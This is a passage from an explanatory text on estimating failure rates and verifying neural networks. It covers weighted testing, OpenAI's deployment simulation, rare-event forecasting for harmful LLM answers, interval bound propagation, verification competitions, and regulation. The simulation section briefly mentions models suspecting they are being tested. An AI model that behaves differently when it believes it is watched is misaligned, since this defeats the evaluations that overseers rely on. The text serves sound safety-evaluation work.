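The bound also depends on what share of failures the oracle detects. If it detects only a third, 3,000 tests without a reported failure give a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The tester also has to set the number of inputs in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 passes in a row from a bad model.

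### Weighting tests by actual use

A tester cannot apply the same formula to inputs chosen by a search algorithm. The search chooses each input partly based on the model's responses to earlier ones, so the inputs are not independent, and the tester usually does not know how often similar inputs occur in use. Three thousand tests without a failure might all use altered versions of the same few pictures.

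To turn selected tests into a failure rate, the tester has to weight them by the operational profile. Wiesbrock uses a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. If the developer promised 90%, one tester would accept the classifier and the other would reject it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is

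4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% ≈ 90.7%

Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs.

For more complicated settings, Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistically extended ontology, a structured description of what can occur in a system's operating environment, with a probability for each combination. For example, if 3/7 of cat and dog pictures show a dog, and a third of dogs are black, the probability that a picture shows a black dog is 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

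The main application is driverless trains, where there are too many combinations of track, signals, weather and other traffic to list by hand. The modeller specifies how often each feature occurs on its own and how features depend on one another, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can use these probabilities to draw new tests or reweight old ones.

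Reweighting works well only if the model fails about equally often throughout each class of inputs. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until this is likely, but admits that testers can hardly do so systematically. A class with no tests has no measured failure rate to weight.

Reweighting also changes how much evidence the tests provide. Suppose a tester tries 1,500 snowy road signs and 1,500 ordinary ones and finds no failures. If only one sign in 10,000 is snowy, the snowy signs provide almost no information about the overall failure rate. The 1,500 ordinary signs give an upper bound of about 0.2%, twice the bound that 3,000 randomly drawn signs would give.

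An overall failure rate can also hide a serious problem for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect a person at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock argues that the system should meet the limit for each group. By the zero-failure rule, showing this would take about 300 million tests per group without a failure.

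### Real conversations as an operational profile

Recorded conversations can serve as the operational profile of a chatbot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses them to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed.

OpenAI researchers compared the simulation's predictions with rates measured after release, focusing on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation came closer to the measured rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases compared. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change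 correctly 92% of the time.

Models also suspected they were being tested about as rarely in these tests as in real use, which removes one source of error. But people may use a new model for different tasks, and then the old conversations will not reflect how often each task comes up. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally lack this kind of evidence because user conversations are private.

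### Failures too rare to sample

Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so much that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur after release. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day.

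One approach is to extrapolate from near-failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate even very small probabilities from the model's output probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce that answer.

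Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so that −log₁₀ Q(n) halves from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. Testers could therefore use 1,000 queries to predict that one query in 100,000 will make the model misbehave at least one time in ten, even if the model never misbehaved during the test.

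They tried this on queries asking for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

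The forecast depends on only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so one unusual query can change it considerably. It also assumes that the queries the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who invents a new kind of query violates that assumption.

Liu and colleagues instead estimate how often a model gives a particular kind of bad answer to one fixed prompt. Their method generates many answers at once and, at intervals, sorts the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end badly. It copies some of those that seem likely to end badly, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate.

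Suppose eight unfinished answers each have a weight of 1/8, and only one seems to be turning toxic. The method replaces that one with four copies, each with a weight of 1/32. It draws four answers from the other seven, allowing repeats, and gives each a weight of 7/32. The weights still add up to 1. If one of the copies ends up toxic and nothing else does, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. With eight ordinary samples, the smallest possible estimate above zero is 1/8, or 12.5%.

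Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, however well the method sorts the answers. Bad sorting makes the estimate more variable. An estimate that is correct on average can still be zero on most runs and much too high on a few, so a single estimate of zero does not set an upper bound on the true value. The method also relies on an automatic score to decide which finished answers are bad, so errors in that score affect the estimate.

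How heavily errors are penalized affects which estimator is best. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often small language models would rank a chosen word fragment first, for probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, three steps with a conditional probability of 1% each give an overall probability of one in a million.

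When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it on a model with two. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to guess too high. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer overestimates. But the models had at most four layers, and the researchers knew the true probabilities, which an auditor of a large model would not know.

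### Proving that no failure exists

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest proof methods, passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single value. A reader can work it out by hand on the toy network from the survey by Huang and colleagues.

If each number in the input (0, 1) can change by up to 0.1, then a lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and b between 0.9 and 1.1. The property to prove is that the second neuron of the second hidden layer stays off for all these inputs. This is true because activating that neuron takes a change of more than 0.105, as calculated earlier for DeepConcolic.

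In the first hidden layer, 4a + b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and −a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The remaining neuron, −2b, is always negative, so it outputs zero. The largest value that interval bounds allow for the target neuron is

3 × 1.5 − 5 × 0.8 = 0.5

This is above zero, so the method cannot prove the property. It combines values that cannot occur together, since 4a + b reaches 1.5 only when b is 1.1, while −a + b falls to 0.8 only when b is 0.9. If the inputs can change by only 0.05, the upper limit is 3 × 1.25 − 5 × 0.9 = −0.75, and the method proves the property.

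A method is sound if every property it marks as proven holds. It is complete if it can also prove every property that holds, given enough time. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. In the example with changes of 0.1, it fails to prove a property that holds.

Tighter methods track how the neurons depend on the input. Here the target neuron equals 17a − 2b as long as no earlier neuron switches on or off. Its maximum is 17 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.1, which proves the property. Dividing the inputs into smaller sets also works. If we split the range of b into eight equal parts and apply interval bounds to each, the highest upper bound is −0.025, so the proof succeeds on every part.

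Branch and bound repeats such splits until it proves the property or finds a violation. In larger networks, tools often split on whether an uncertain neuron is on or off. Thirty uncertain neurons can give more than a billion combinations, although good bounds let a tool rule out many of them at once.

### How far formal verification has scaled

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of two researchers.

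The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
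| ImageNet pictures (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is by far the largest of these networks, but some of its 18 properties allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny versions of a now common design. Their developers used fewer layers and replaced one standard operation to make them easier to verify. Even so, the winner failed to solve 77 of 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds each.

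Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the pictures with known violations, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could score very well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. To catch unsound tools, the competition included a benchmark of problems with violations that ordinary attacks rarely find, and the winner's only wrong answer was on that benchmark.

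Rounding is another source of error. Many verification algorithms treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round each result, so very close to a boundary a network may give a different answer from the one the analysis predicts. The organisers suggest that future competitions might require tools to output proofs that others can check.

For image classifiers, proofs usually cover only part of the test set. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained to make its robustness easy to prove, classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. A verifier proved for 66.0% of the pictures that no change of up to 2/255 would cause an error. Across six such classifiers and 60,000 problems, the verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit on 5% of the problems.

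The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, also covers less than its name might suggest. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools verify only this small network. The winning tool solved all 1,080 problems, but in 662 of them the property was false.

### Stating a property worth proving

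Goodfellow and Papernot identify two limits of proofs about small changes to known pictures. Nobody can list every picture the classifier might be given, and the set of inputs that should share a label is larger and more irregular than a small region around one picture. A proof can also concern the wrong property, as happened with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered until people read them differently.

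Proofs can support broader claims when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. The networks for aircraft collision warnings take only five numbers, describing the position and movement of two aircraft. A property can therefore cover whole ranges of encounters instead of small changes to recorded ones. The original verification of these properties took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

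A generative model can produce similarly meaningful inputs for picture classifiers. In one benchmark, researchers connected a generator that slants handwritten digits to a digit classifier and treated the two as a single network. Each property required the classifier to label every picture correctly when the generator's settings varied within a given range. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 of the properties and finding violations of the other 8. A limit on pixel changes would either exclude strong slants or include many pictures that are not slanted digits.

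Another benchmark connects a generator of runway pictures to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. The winner proved for 59 of 60 cases that the steering command stayed within the expected range.

Such a proof covers every picture the generator can draw from the chosen settings, but not pictures a real camera takes of the same situation. The range of settings must also be small enough that the correct output is clear throughout, so the developer still needs an oracle.

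### What regulators and standards ask for

In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found that no published standard dealt specifically with certifying learned systems. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, and the car standard ISO 26262 both relied on engineers having written the program's rules. A newer car standard, ISO/PAS 21448, also covered hazards that occur without a malfunction. This is closer to the problem of a network that works as trained but not as intended. However, the standard set no strict criteria for adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs.

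The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since developed more specific guidance, which separates training a model from verifying it. Developers check the trained model against its requirements with data they kept out of training, then check it again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The second check matters because compressing a network can change its answers, as the TensorFuzz experiments showed. EASA first published this guidance in concept papers, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

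ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 explains how to apply established software-testing standards to AI systems. It is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. It helps testers organise their work but does not set a maximum failure rate for all models.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release, using predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Providers choose the thresholds, so two of them could test similar products against different failure rates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing.

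The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How test results support a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers in aviation, rail and other industries used safety cases long before neural networks became common. Test results are part of the evidence, and developers have to explain why the results support the claim.

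A developer might claim that the road-sign classifier misreads fewer than one sign in 1,000 in a particular country. Reading a random sample of 3,000 signs without error supports that claim directly, provided the labels are correct and the signs represent actual use. A proof that small changes in brightness cannot alter the classifier's answer for certain signs supports a narrower claim. A long search that finds no failures makes it less likely that easily found faults remain, but the developer cannot convert the length of the search into a failure rate.

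The argument should also address failures. If the classifier misreads one in five snowy signs, the overall claim may still be true, because such signs are rare. The developer could still decide that the danger is unacceptable and require the car to hand control to the driver in snow. The safety case would then need evidence that the car detects snow reliably and that the driver can take over in time.

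The assumptions also have to remain true after release. More snow would change the operational profile, a new camera would change the pictures, and retraining would change the weights. After any of these changes, the developer has to decide which evidence still applies and repeat the tests whose results no longer support the claim.
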